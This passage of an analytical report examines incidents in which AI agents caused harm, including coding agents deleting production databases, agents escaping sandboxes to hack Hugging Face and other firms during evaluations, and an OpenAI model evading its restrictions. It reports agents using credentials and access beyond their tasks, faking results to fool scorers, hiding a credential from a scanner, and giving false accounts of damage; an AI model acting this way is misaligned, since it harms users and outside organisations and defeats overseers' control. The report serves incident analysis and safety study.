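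VentureBeat and ComplexDiscovery call the incident a case of the "confused deputy", a problem that the computer scientist Norm Hardy described in 1988, in which a program with high privileges is tricked into using them for someone who lacks them. For example, a printing service that can read every file in an office might print the payroll for a junior clerk who asks for it. The term doesn't fit the Meta incident well if the agent only gave advice. The agent presumably needed credentials to post on the forum, but the employee was the one who could change access to the data. In ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, Nik Kairinos, who runs the AI safety company RAIDS AI, said the agent needed no privileged access, only "a human to trust its output".

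The appropriate remedy depends on which account is correct. VentureBeat recommends keeping an inventory of agents, giving them short-lived credentials and checking what they do after they log in. Those measures could stop an agent from changing access rules itself, but they would do little to stop an authorised employee from making the same change after reading bad advice.

### Whether a human could have done the same

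In a statement to The Verge, which Landymore reproduces, Meta's spokesperson said the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson said the employee knew the answer came from a bot, citing a disclaimer in the footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. The spokesperson added that the engineer who acted on the answer could have avoided the incident by knowing better or making other checks, and that a human could also have given bad advice.

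That is true of this type of error but, like Amazon's similar defence of Kiro, it doesn't show what caused this incident. The agent made no difference only if the employee would otherwise have got equally harmful advice from someone else or made the same mistake without help.

Neither seems likely. People who don't know the answer to a forum question usually say nothing, but an agent asked to analyse the question will usually answer it. The engineer may have turned to the agent because they didn't know the answer. Without the agent, the employee might have heard from someone who knew the system, or had to wait. The employee may still have been about to try the same change anyway, or the agent may have repeated an error that many engineers at Meta would have made. On the public evidence, the agent's advice was more likely than not a cause.

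The disclaimer does little to change this. The employee could tell from it where the answer came from, but not whether it was right. If the agent's answers are usually good, employees will get used to following them, and a notice that appears under every answer won't help them pick out a bad one. Meta's point about the disclaimer does show that the employee had reason to be careful, so the decision to act without further checks was probably also a cause.

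The thread itself would help settle the matter by showing whether anyone else had replied and whether the advice matched Meta's own instructions for the system. Meta probably has a detailed account of the rest. A former Instagram engineer who ran more than 50 of these incidents explains in *How Meta runs blameless Post-mortems at scale* (hamy.xyz, 2024) that staff record the root cause, with references to the code, and a timeline from the start of the incident to the fix. The reviews are "blameless", meaning they aim to prevent a repeat rather than punish anyone. Meta's public statement focuses more on what one engineer should have known. A blameless review would also cover why the systems let that engineer's mistake do so much damage.

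### Why one person's action exposed so much

According to Engadget, Meta's internal report attributed the breach to other, unspecified issues as well as the bad advice.

Large organisations usually grant access through groups and shared rules, because setting permissions for each person and file would be unmanageable. For example, everyone in the payments team might be able to read a certain database. If someone adds a large group to the wrong rule, or loosens a rule that many databases share, thousands of people may gain access at once. A chain reaction like the one The Decoder describes could have started this way, but Meta has not said what the employee changed.

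An access system can guard against such mistakes by requiring a second person to approve any change that affects sensitive data, or by refusing a change that would open that data to an unusually large group. It can also raise an alarm and restore the old settings automatically. Meta has not said which of these protections it had. The exposure lasted nearly two hours, so any automatic reversal either failed or did not cover this kind of change.

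Gidi Cohen, who runs the security firm Bonfy.AI, told Knowles that neither the engineer nor the agent had any lasting sense of who should see the data. He proposes that agents use a separate tool to check whether information is safe to use or send before they act. His company sells such a tool, and nobody has shown that it would have caught this mistake. He is probably right that an agent can give technically plausible advice without information about who is supposed to have access. But many engineers would lack that information too, which is a reason for the access system to check the change itself.

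Meta had another internal exposure after it began tracking employees' work laptops in April. WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports that the exposed tables included private conversations and performance data, and that employees asked why the company's privacy reviews had not prevented the exposure. The two incidents may have had different causes, but a second exposure so soon after the first makes it more plausible that Meta's controls on internal data were generally weak.

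Stricter access controls might have stopped the March exposure whether the bad advice came from an agent or a colleague, so weak controls were probably a cause alongside the agent's advice.

### The model and the safeguards

It is unknown whether the incident involved a released model, let alone a frontier model, because neither Meta nor The Information has named the model behind the agent. "In-house" describes only the tool, so the agent might have run on a model Meta had already released, one it was still testing or another company's model. The comparison with OpenClaw doesn't identify the model either, because OpenClaw can work with different models.

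The condition about normal safeguards is easier to assess, because the employees seem to have been doing ordinary work and nobody has reported that they switched off a protection. ComplexDiscovery claims, without giving evidence, that the agent was supposed to answer the engineer privately. If so, a safeguard failed, but if the agent was allowed to post without asking, Meta's usual setup lacked that safeguard. Either case counts as normal use. So does the employee's failure to make further checks, unless Meta's rules required them.

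The agent posted on the forum itself, but its role in the exposure was only to give advice. This was clearly internal use, and AI was probably a cause, but there is too little evidence to call the incident major. The data was sensitive and may have concerned many people. However, the people who gained access were Meta employees, the company closed the gap within about two hours, and no misuse has come to light. This assessment could change if Meta's records showed that employees had copied user data while they had access.

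## Production databases deleted by coding agents at small companies

Outsiders can only partly reconstruct what happened at Amazon and Meta, because the companies hold the records. The owners of three much smaller organisations described how a coding agent deleted live data, and they published some of what the agent wrote and ran. The organisations are PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies; DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering; and SaaStr, a community for people building software businesses. All three got their data back.

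### PocketOS and the borrowed token

On 24 April 2026, an agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. The agent ran in Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a block of storage at the hosting company Railway.

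To do that, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created this token for adding and removing web addresses, but it also allowed much more. The agent used it to send Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with the identifier of a volume that held the live database. Railway's system carried out the request immediately, without requiring confirmation. Crane says it took nine seconds.

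The backups seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails.

When Crane published his account, more than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway could not yet tell him whether it could recover the data. Railway recovered it soon afterwards, as reported by Tom's Hardware and by Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway keeps separate off-site backups in case of disasters. Anyone who read only Crane's post would have thought that three months of bookings were permanently lost.

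Crane wrote that every Railway token was in effect all-powerful. Railway's Abdelwahab replied that customers could limit a token to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and that this token had the widest access available. He conceded that Railway's set-up process didn't make the choice obvious. But a narrower token might still have allowed the deletion. Crane needed the token to manage web addresses, probably those of the live service, and none of the limits Abdelwahab lists for such tokens would have allowed that work while forbidding deletions.

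### DataTalks.Club and the old state file

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of DataTalks.Club, lost the site's production database while using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a different website to AWS on the evening of 26 February 2026. Grigorev writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that the agent advised him to keep the two sites' systems separate, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

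He managed both with Terraform, a program that builds and deletes cloud systems from a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists what it has built. Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing systems and began building duplicates. He noticed, stopped it, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was doing this, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to his new computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of systems. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real course platform. Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then wrote that it could not finish the job as planned and would run `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything listed in the state file. That seemed logical to him, so he let it go ahead.

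The command deleted the course platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups. The database held two and a half years of students' work, including 1,943,200 rows in one table. AWS's support staff found a backup that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. He names Claude Code but not the model it was running.

According to Fortune, the root cause was a small setup mistake on a new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates but not the deletion. If the agent had left the current state file in place, the same command should have removed only the duplicates. The agent's replacement of the file therefore mattered at least as much as the missing file, as did Grigorev's decision to let an agent run Terraform without reviewing the list of what it would delete.

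### SaaStr and the empty database

The SaaStr case is the most famous and the hardest to reconstruct. In July 2025, SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from plain-language requests. According to SaaStr, after nine days and over 100 hours of work, the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

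Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that, in Lemkin's screenshots, the agent identified the command as `npm run db:push`, which runs whatever script the project has stored as `db:push`. Such scripts usually change a database's structure to match the one recorded in the code. Prisma, which makes database tools, describes its own version this way. If a table is missing from the code's record, the script may delete the table and all its data.

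However, the agent also wrote that it had run the command because the database "appeared empty". If the database was empty, something else had already removed the data. Otherwise, the agent may have misread a failed query and then destroyed the records itself. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes a post in which Lemkin raised the possibility that Replit had deleted the database "between my last session and now", which would fit the data being lost before the agent ran the command. The Stack noted that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so readers can't tell which happened.

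The agent was able to do the damage because Replit used one database for both testing and live data, and the agent had direct access to it. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capitals, but nothing in Replit's software enforced it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began giving each app separate databases for development and live use. Replit (2026) later announced that the agent could view and query live databases, which restored some of the access that the separation had removed.

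The model was probably Claude Sonnet 4. Replit (2025) said in a May update note that this model now powered the agent, and Heise reports that Lemkin was using it instead of Claude Opus 4, apparently because of cost and performance. The Stack reports that he used both. Sonnet 4 was a released model, but it was the cheaper of the two, so it is debatable whether it counts as a frontier model.

### What the session logs establish

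A coding agent's session log records the user's instructions, the model's replies, and each command with its output, in order. Such a log can show whether the agent itself chose to delete something. This remains unclear for Kiro at Amazon, where the claim that the agent chose to delete an environment rests on unnamed sources. For PocketOS, Crane published the request that deleted the volume, and Railway confirmed it. Grigorev says AWS's support staff confirmed receiving a request to delete the database and all its backups.

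A short time between action and damage also makes it easier to attribute a failure to an agent. If an agent wrote faulty code months before a failure, other people may have since changed the code or the systems around it. At PocketOS, the data disappeared within seconds of the agent's request, which makes another explanation very unlikely.

Abdelwahab explains that Railway, the hosting company, treated the agent's request exactly as it would have treated one from an engineer's script. Railway could tell from its own records that someone had used a valid token, but only evidence from PocketOS's side could establish that an agent had used it. This is a practical reason for companies to keep provenance records.

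None of the three owners published a complete log. Crane printed the request and the agent's later explanation, Lemkin posted screenshots, and Grigorev wrote a narrative that quotes some of the agent's messages. A complete log from PocketOS would show how Crane had worded the task and whether Cursor had asked anyone to approve the command. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway and had contacted lawyers, so he had an interest in how the incident was portrayed, and Railway had a product to defend. Crane and Railway's agreement about the request is more convincing because they had opposing interests and disagreed about much else. Grigorev's account is credible partly because he blames himself.

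### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Even a complete log would not fully show why an agent acted as it did. When Crane asked his agent for its reasons, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane published this reply as a written confession. Futurism warned that his account relied heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis and so was not fully reliable.

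A language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other reply, by continuing the text it is given. Here that text included a disastrous deletion and a question about its cause, so an admission of fault was likely whether or not it described what had led to the deletion. The explanation may still be right, since an agent working in staging could easily have mistaken the volume for a staging volume. But a person could have inferred the same explanation from the log, so the confession adds little to what the log already shows. Anything the model wrote about its plan before the deletion would be better evidence, though still not proof.

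In its confession, the agent quoted a rule against "destructive/irreversible git commands" and admitted breaking it. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command, so the rule as written didn't cover what the agent had done. Crane's claim that the agent had violated every safety rule is stronger than this quotation supports.

Replit's agent wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed all versions of the database and that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation already said that a rollback covers database changes. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" deserves no more trust than its statement about restoring the data.

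An agent can also report damage it didn't do. In *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, a post on Railway's support forum, danniel-porto (2026) complained that Railway's own agent had reported erasing his data. An automated reply pointed out that his screenshots marked the deletion as "Discarded", meaning it had never taken effect. The thread is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible because Railway's agent is designed to hold destructive changes until the user has reviewed them. When an agent's account conflicts with the recorded commands and their results, investigators should rely on the record.

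### Backups and broad credentials

Amazon's and Meta's defence, that a person could have made the same mistake, applies here too. Anyone who sent the same request with Crane's token would have deleted the same volume. Engineers were accidentally deleting databases before agents existed, sometimes because their tools suggested destructive commands. Prisma acknowledges that when a database got into a state its older versions couldn't manage, they suggested a command that wipes the whole database. People followed that suggestion, and agents later did too.

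Grigorev similarly criticized himself for relying too much on the agent, not fully testing whether he could restore his backups, and making the database too easy to delete. He has since stored backups where Terraform can't reach them and stopped letting agents run commands. Railway now waits 48 hours before carrying out any deletion requested through its API, the interface that programs use, as it already did for deletions requested on its website. Most of these measures would protect against careless people as well as agents.

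But weak backups and broad credentials don't explain why anyone issued the command, just as excess permissions didn't at AWS. An engineer at PocketOS who found mismatched credentials in staging would probably have asked a colleague or looked up the right ones. It would be strange to take a token from an unrelated file and delete storage with it. AI was very probably a cause there, together with the token's excessive access.

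AI was also more likely than not a cause of the DataTalks.Club deletion, but the case is less clear. A tired engineer working with two state files late in the evening could have made the same mistake by hand. Grigorev knows Terraform well enough to teach it, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, and he still approved the command. However, an engineer working by hand would have swapped the state file themselves and so known about it. Terraform would also normally have listed everything it was about to delete and waited for a "yes", but the agent's command used an option that skips this confirmation. At SaaStr, the probability that AI was a cause is harder to judge because nobody has established when the data disappeared.

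### Too small to be major

The PocketOS failure comes closest to a major incident because it disrupted other businesses for more than a day. Crane doesn't say how many, but he describes both his company and its customers as small. The rental companies kept operating by doing a lot of work manually, and Railway recovered the data. DataTalks.Club's platform was down for about a day while students were finishing a course. Lemkin said his app was a demo, although it contained real data. None of these incidents was close to the scale of the CrowdStrike or AWS failures.

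PocketOS clearly fails only the size condition. The company was using a released frontier model on its own systems, AI was very probably a cause, and Crane says he had set explicit safety rules for the project. He doesn't mention whether Cursor's approval prompts were on, so the case probably, but not certainly, meets the condition about normal safeguards. The damage was limited partly because the company was small. The same request at a large bank could do far more harm, but a large bank is also more likely to have narrow credentials that would block the request or separate backups that would let it recover quickly.

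### Why the known cases come from small companies

A founder can decide alone to publish an embarrassing failure, and may gain from doing so. Crane publicly alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes and later invited reporters to contact him, so publicity was a way to get help. Grigorev and Lemkin both write for audiences interested in software, who can learn from an account of a deleted database. An engineer at a large company usually needs permission to publish a similar account, and the company must consider its customers, investors and lawyers. AWS, for example, never released its postmortem of the Kiro incident.

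The programmer Herb Sutter wrote in *Poll* that he regularly hears from companies in many industries about agents that unexpectedly deleted production data. His reports are second-hand and name no companies, but they suggest that the published cases are only a fraction of the total. If large companies report few deletions, they may have better protections, or they may be keeping the deletions private. The published cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, since nobody knows how many deletions stayed private or how many similar sessions ended without harm. Failures that are quick and easy to describe, such as a database deleted in nine seconds, are also more likely to be published than an agent's faulty calculation that nobody noticed for months.

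## AI developers' agents that entered outside systems in 2026

In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, whereas the coding agents that deleted databases at small companies had destroyed their own users' data. Both developers searched their records and published what they found, so AI's role in the break-ins is not in doubt. The break-ins may not count as ordinary internal use of a released model, because they happened during tests for which the developers had deliberately switched off protections that customers get.

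### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a software flaw and must build a working attack that uses it. The agents ran in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI left out its classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests, to find the upper limit of what the models could do.

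In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI writes that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for another way to earn a passing score. They left messages for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet.

Between 10 and 13 July, agents collected credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and exploited flaws in the company's systems to gain more and more access. They ran code on 41 of the production workers that serve its datasets, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took production credentials and what OpenAI calls limited internal data. It seems reasonable to call the breach major because the agents controlled parts of a platform that many developers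 rely on and could have done far more damage, although the data taken would by itself make it moderate.

Most of the activity came from a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never intended to release. The rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. GPT-5.6 agents ran code on one Hugging Face worker, copied some private data into a public dataset and read ten protected rows from another. They used an attack that other agents had already worked out and a credential from the shared message board, so GPT-5.6 might not have got that far without the prototype.

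Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. On 21 July, eight days after the attack ended, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier warnings. In late May, an internal team saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led responders to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the package server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Stopping the tests in June would probably have prevented the attack, so OpenAI's decisions also helped cause it.

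### Matching two sets of records

OpenAI discovered its responsibility while investigating unusual activity that at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. A monitoring tool flagged the activity in OpenAI's research systems on 19 July, and responders then found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that it had already done so.

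Hugging Face had replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own break-in, and had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same third-party account. The two organisations had found the same traces in separate records, which is much stronger evidence than either set alone. Hugging Face's logs showed an intruder using certain credentials, but OpenAI's records were needed to establish that agents had obtained them during a test.

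### What outside investigators added

OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine its records at its offices for six days over three visits. Two were from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one was from the safety group Redwood Research. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

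The investigators worked from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and chains of thought, the text a model writes as it reasons. OpenAI first gave them about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out that this sample was incomplete, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that a simple search had matched to the board, some of which were also in the first sample. To check how complete the larger set was, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Readers of a company's own report usually can't tell whether it used all the records or a convenient selection.

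This access also let Wijk and colleagues check OpenAI's account of which models were involved. OpenAI had a commercial interest in blaming an experimental model rather than one it sells. They found that about 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on the prototype and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol, which supports OpenAI's account. They had to rely on OpenAI's word that it had never meant to release the prototype, and they could not run that model themselves.

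Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had gone to Hugging Face for answers to the test, and OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The transcripts make this plausible, because the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers within hours of setting up the board. They did not submit these answers because they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had. The difference in motive matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better would not have removed the agents' reason for attacking.

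The investigators also found that about 7 percent of the transcripts contained faked results. Agents had learned to make it look as if they had run one command when they had run another. The cases found were small, obvious tests, which the agents linked in their reasoning to fooling the scorer, not people. OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI means that no agent altered a log after it was written, because a log can accurately record a faked result. In the PocketOS and SaaStr cases, the recorded commands were more reliable than the agents' explanations. With more capable agents, investigators may need to compare recorded commands with logs from systems the agents can't reach.

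The investigation had several limits. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read dated from 7 July or later. They agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how much damage was done or how OpenAI had handled the warnings. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to keep companies willing to share such records. They also had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made errors that they didn't catch for some time.

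These limits cast more doubt on the report's finer details than on its main findings, which rest on many messages and transcripts. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the results.

### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems, at three organisations in all. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a simulated network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding with Irregular,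 the firm that provided the test environment.

Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious harm. The made-up company it was supposed to attack shared its name with a real website. In four runs, the model attacked the real company, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but this never made it stop.

Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from it to get further into the company's systems. Mythos 5 had reasoned early on that publishing the package would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then persuaded itself it was in a simulation.

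An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic had switched off the classifiers and monitoring it uses for customers, but the models still had their safety training. Anthropic describes the incidents as closer to an "operational failure" than to a failure of the models' values. The open connection was a cause, since none of the break-ins could have happened without it. But Anthropic also writes that a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths to which Mythos 5 went that this was no longer an exercise, so compared with a competent person in the same position, AI was also a cause.

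The earliest incidents date from April, so some went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic found all three within two days of starting its review on 23 July, notified the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it had reached by the time of publication had not noticed the intrusions. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 both became commercial models, but Anthropic does not say when each model's runs took place, so it is unclear whether customers could buy them at the time.

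### The paused model and the Medicare portal

Outside hacking tests, OpenAI also had trouble with an agent. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which the company published on 20 July, describes an unreleased general-purpose model built to work on its own for very long periods. A limited group of staff had been using it under monitoring. When the model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way around it, whereas earlier models had given up.

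In one internal evaluation, the model improved a method for training a small language model. It was told to post the result only on OpenAI's internal Slack chat. Instead, it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the result on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, as the benchmark's rules asked. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. In another case, the model disguised a credential to get it past a security scanner while trying to recover other systems' private solutions.

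The sandbox and the approval system were apparently on, but they checked each action separately and didn't detect what a series of actions was leading to. OpenAI paused access and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. OpenAI judged the ones the monitor missed to be minor, including a command that would have stopped every process the model could reach on its machine if it had not timed out.

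OpenAI does not give a date for the pause, but it restored access several weeks before it published the post, so the public learned of the problem at least several weeks late. OpenAI wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access, but that assurance depends on how much its monitoring detects. On the day the post appeared, OpenAI's responders were discovering that agents from its research environment had been inside Hugging Face's systems a week earlier.

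In June 2026, an OpenAI agent also opened non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal. The model, the agent's task and the protections in place determine whether this incident meets the conditions, and its severity depends on whether the files contained patients' records.

### Whether these cases answer the question

AI was a cause of the incidents in the table, so the verdict depends on the other conditions.

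| Incident | Released model | Setting | Normal safeguards | Major harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Only for a small part of the attack | Hacking test | No | Probably |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Unclear for two models, no for one | Hacking tests | No | Probably not |
| OpenAI's paused model | No | Staff use and an internal evaluation | Apparently | No |

None of them meets every condition. The argument for excluding them is strongest for the hacking tests, because the developers told the models to attack something and removed protections that might have stopped them. OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its products allow. In its later experiments, using the instructions and software that customers use could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside the test more than a hundredfold. Anthropic says its commercial safeguards would have blocked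 what its models did. Wijk and colleagues thought classifiers would probably have blocked many of the actions against Hugging Face, but they did not test this.

These incidents are worth taking into account partly because the models involved are similar to released ones. The prototype was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and GPT-5.6 agents joined the same attack. Agents also tried to get into systems when nobody had asked them to hack. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task with links to files it couldn't open. It tried to break into the package server to get online, but failed. Five days later, an agent looking for a missing protein database used a Hugging Face user's exposed token to search for it. The PocketOS agent, which ran on a released model, similarly used a token it had found.

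Faulty settings also occur in ordinary use. Anthropic's tests went wrong because two organisations misunderstood each other about an internet connection. The excess permissions at AWS and the shared database at Replit were similar faults. Customers may also leave protections off, such as the mode OpenAI recommends in which a second model reviews an agent's riskier actions. A classifier designed to detect hacking would probably not stop an agent from using a valid password to delete a database. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

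The hacking tests are good evidence of what current models can do when protections fail, but not of how often that happens at work. Six of the runs Anthropic reviewed were harmful, or about one in 23,500, but that rate doesn't apply to ordinary work such as programming at a bank, where agents aren't asked to break into networks. The paused model and the spreadsheet task are more relevant to everyday work, although both involved unreleased models and did little or no harm. Together, these cases make a serious incident with a released model more plausible, but they don't show that one has happened.

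These incidents also make the absence of known cases less reassuring. Anthropic could find its breaches because it had kept the transcripts, and it began looking only after OpenAI's announcement. A company that keeps no transcripts could have a similar incident and blame an unknown intruder, or never notice it.

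## The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

Microsoft denied that AI had anything to do with the failure that cut off its customers' email for almost a day in November 2026, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic admitted that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Microsoft has published a fairly detailed account of how the failure spread, and no AI agent appears in it. But the outage depended on faulty code, and the public still doesn't know whether a person or a model wrote it.

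Exchange Online, the service that stores and delivers email for Outlook users, was down worldwide from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 UTC the next day. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries. In Britain, the outage disrupted hundreds of hospitals, GP practices and community health services, and some staff went back to paper records. It also affected courts in Singapore and a computer service for Japanese government employees. Mint's *What is 'Code Red' declared by Microsoft after historic Outlook, Teams outage*, which drew on memos seen by Reuters, reports that Jason Henderson, who runs the core of Microsoft 365, told staff that no earlier outage had left so many customers without email for so long.

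The consultancy Anderson Economic Group estimated that the outage affected roughly 420 million people and cost employers and users about $7 billion, according to CBS News' *Epic tech fails now do more economic harm than many natural disasters* (2026). That is about $17 a person, or less than an hour's pay for many office workers in rich countries. The estimate is not obviously too high for a day without email, but its accuracy depends on how much of the delayed work people did later. Cuthbertson notes in *Microsoft outage is 'one of the most economically damaging in history'* that nobody can accurately measure the total, but the outage would count as major even if it had cost a tenth of the estimate.

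### The defect in the July fix

Connections to many Microsoft 365 services first pass through a group of servers called a gateway. In July 2026, Microsoft began installing a fix made specifically for these servers, and it reached all of them over several weeks. The fix ran for more than three months without visible trouble, but it contained a defect that could cause lock contention in the part of Windows that handles incoming connections.

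A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, such as a list of open connections. Without it, two tasks might change the list at the same moment and corrupt it. Lock contention occurs when many tasks queue for the same resource and work stalls, as iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* explains.

Such a queue can be harmless for months and then suddenly grow very long. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each task holds the lock for an average of 10 microseconds. The server can handle at most 100,000 tasks a second, however powerful it is. In a standard model of queues, with tasks arriving at random, an average of 9 tasks are waiting or using the lock when 90,000 arrive per second. At 99,000 per second, the average is 99, so a 10 percent increase in traffic makes the queue eleven times as long. Above 100,000, the queue keeps growing until the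 server runs out of memory. Microsoft hasn't published enough detail to show how closely its defect followed this model, but the servers did run out of memory and processing power.

More powerful machines made the problem worse. A processor with more cores can run more tasks at once, so more of them compete for the lock. The fix passed Microsoft's laboratory tests, which mostly ran on machines with fewer cores and had a different mix of traffic than customers produced.

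### How the gateway failed

At 01:07 UTC on 12 November, a routing problem in Microsoft's US East region made Teams connections time out. In response, an automatic system moved Teams traffic to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Issues 'Code Red' After Historic Outlook and Teams Outage*. Microsoft keeps two gateway systems so that services can switch between them when one has trouble, and it considers such switches routine.

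Nearly 14 percent of the shared gateway's capacity was already out of service, so each remaining server carried about 16 percent more traffic than usual even before Teams traffic was added. Microsoft said the gateway had enough spare capacity to cope with that reduction alone. The servers kept working for about 15 hours after the switch, until North American traffic reached its daily peak and they began to hit the defect.

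When a server stops responding, Microsoft's traffic management normally sends its users to a healthy one. This time, the extra traffic triggered the same defect in the healthy servers. If 80 percent of the servers in a group fail, each of the others receives five times its usual load. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers were unresponsive. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible for its Copilot assistant and AI agents, called this a "cascading failure" in a summary that Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes.

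Microsoft divides the gateway into thousands of units, with barriers meant to keep a failure inside one part of the system. The barriers failed in this outage, and when North American capacity ran out, traffic moved to other regions and overloaded servers there. Lamanna attributed the barriers' failure to "a separate issue", which he did not describe, according to iTnews.

### Why recovery took almost a day

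Engineers took three hours to determine that they were dealing with too many unavailable servers rather than just a surge in traffic. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) dates that finding to 19:20 UTC. Restarting the servers did not help, because the waiting traffic overwhelmed them as soon as they came back. A backlog had also delayed AWS's recovery in October 2025.

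Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change helped little because the change was months old. Engineers instead wrote an update that restored the earlier version of the code. They had to take servers out of service in large groups, restart them, install the update, restart them again and return them to service. The update first took effect on part of the gateway at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began. Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive recovered earlier because they could use the other gateway, but Exchange Online could not.

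### How Microsoft's explanation changed

In its first public explanation, on 13 November, Microsoft blamed an issue during "an earlier network capacity upgrade" that surfaced after a recent change to the network (NDTV Profit, 2026). It did not mention a faulty fix. The preliminary report of 15 November and the summary Lamanna posted the next day both traced the outage to the July fix.

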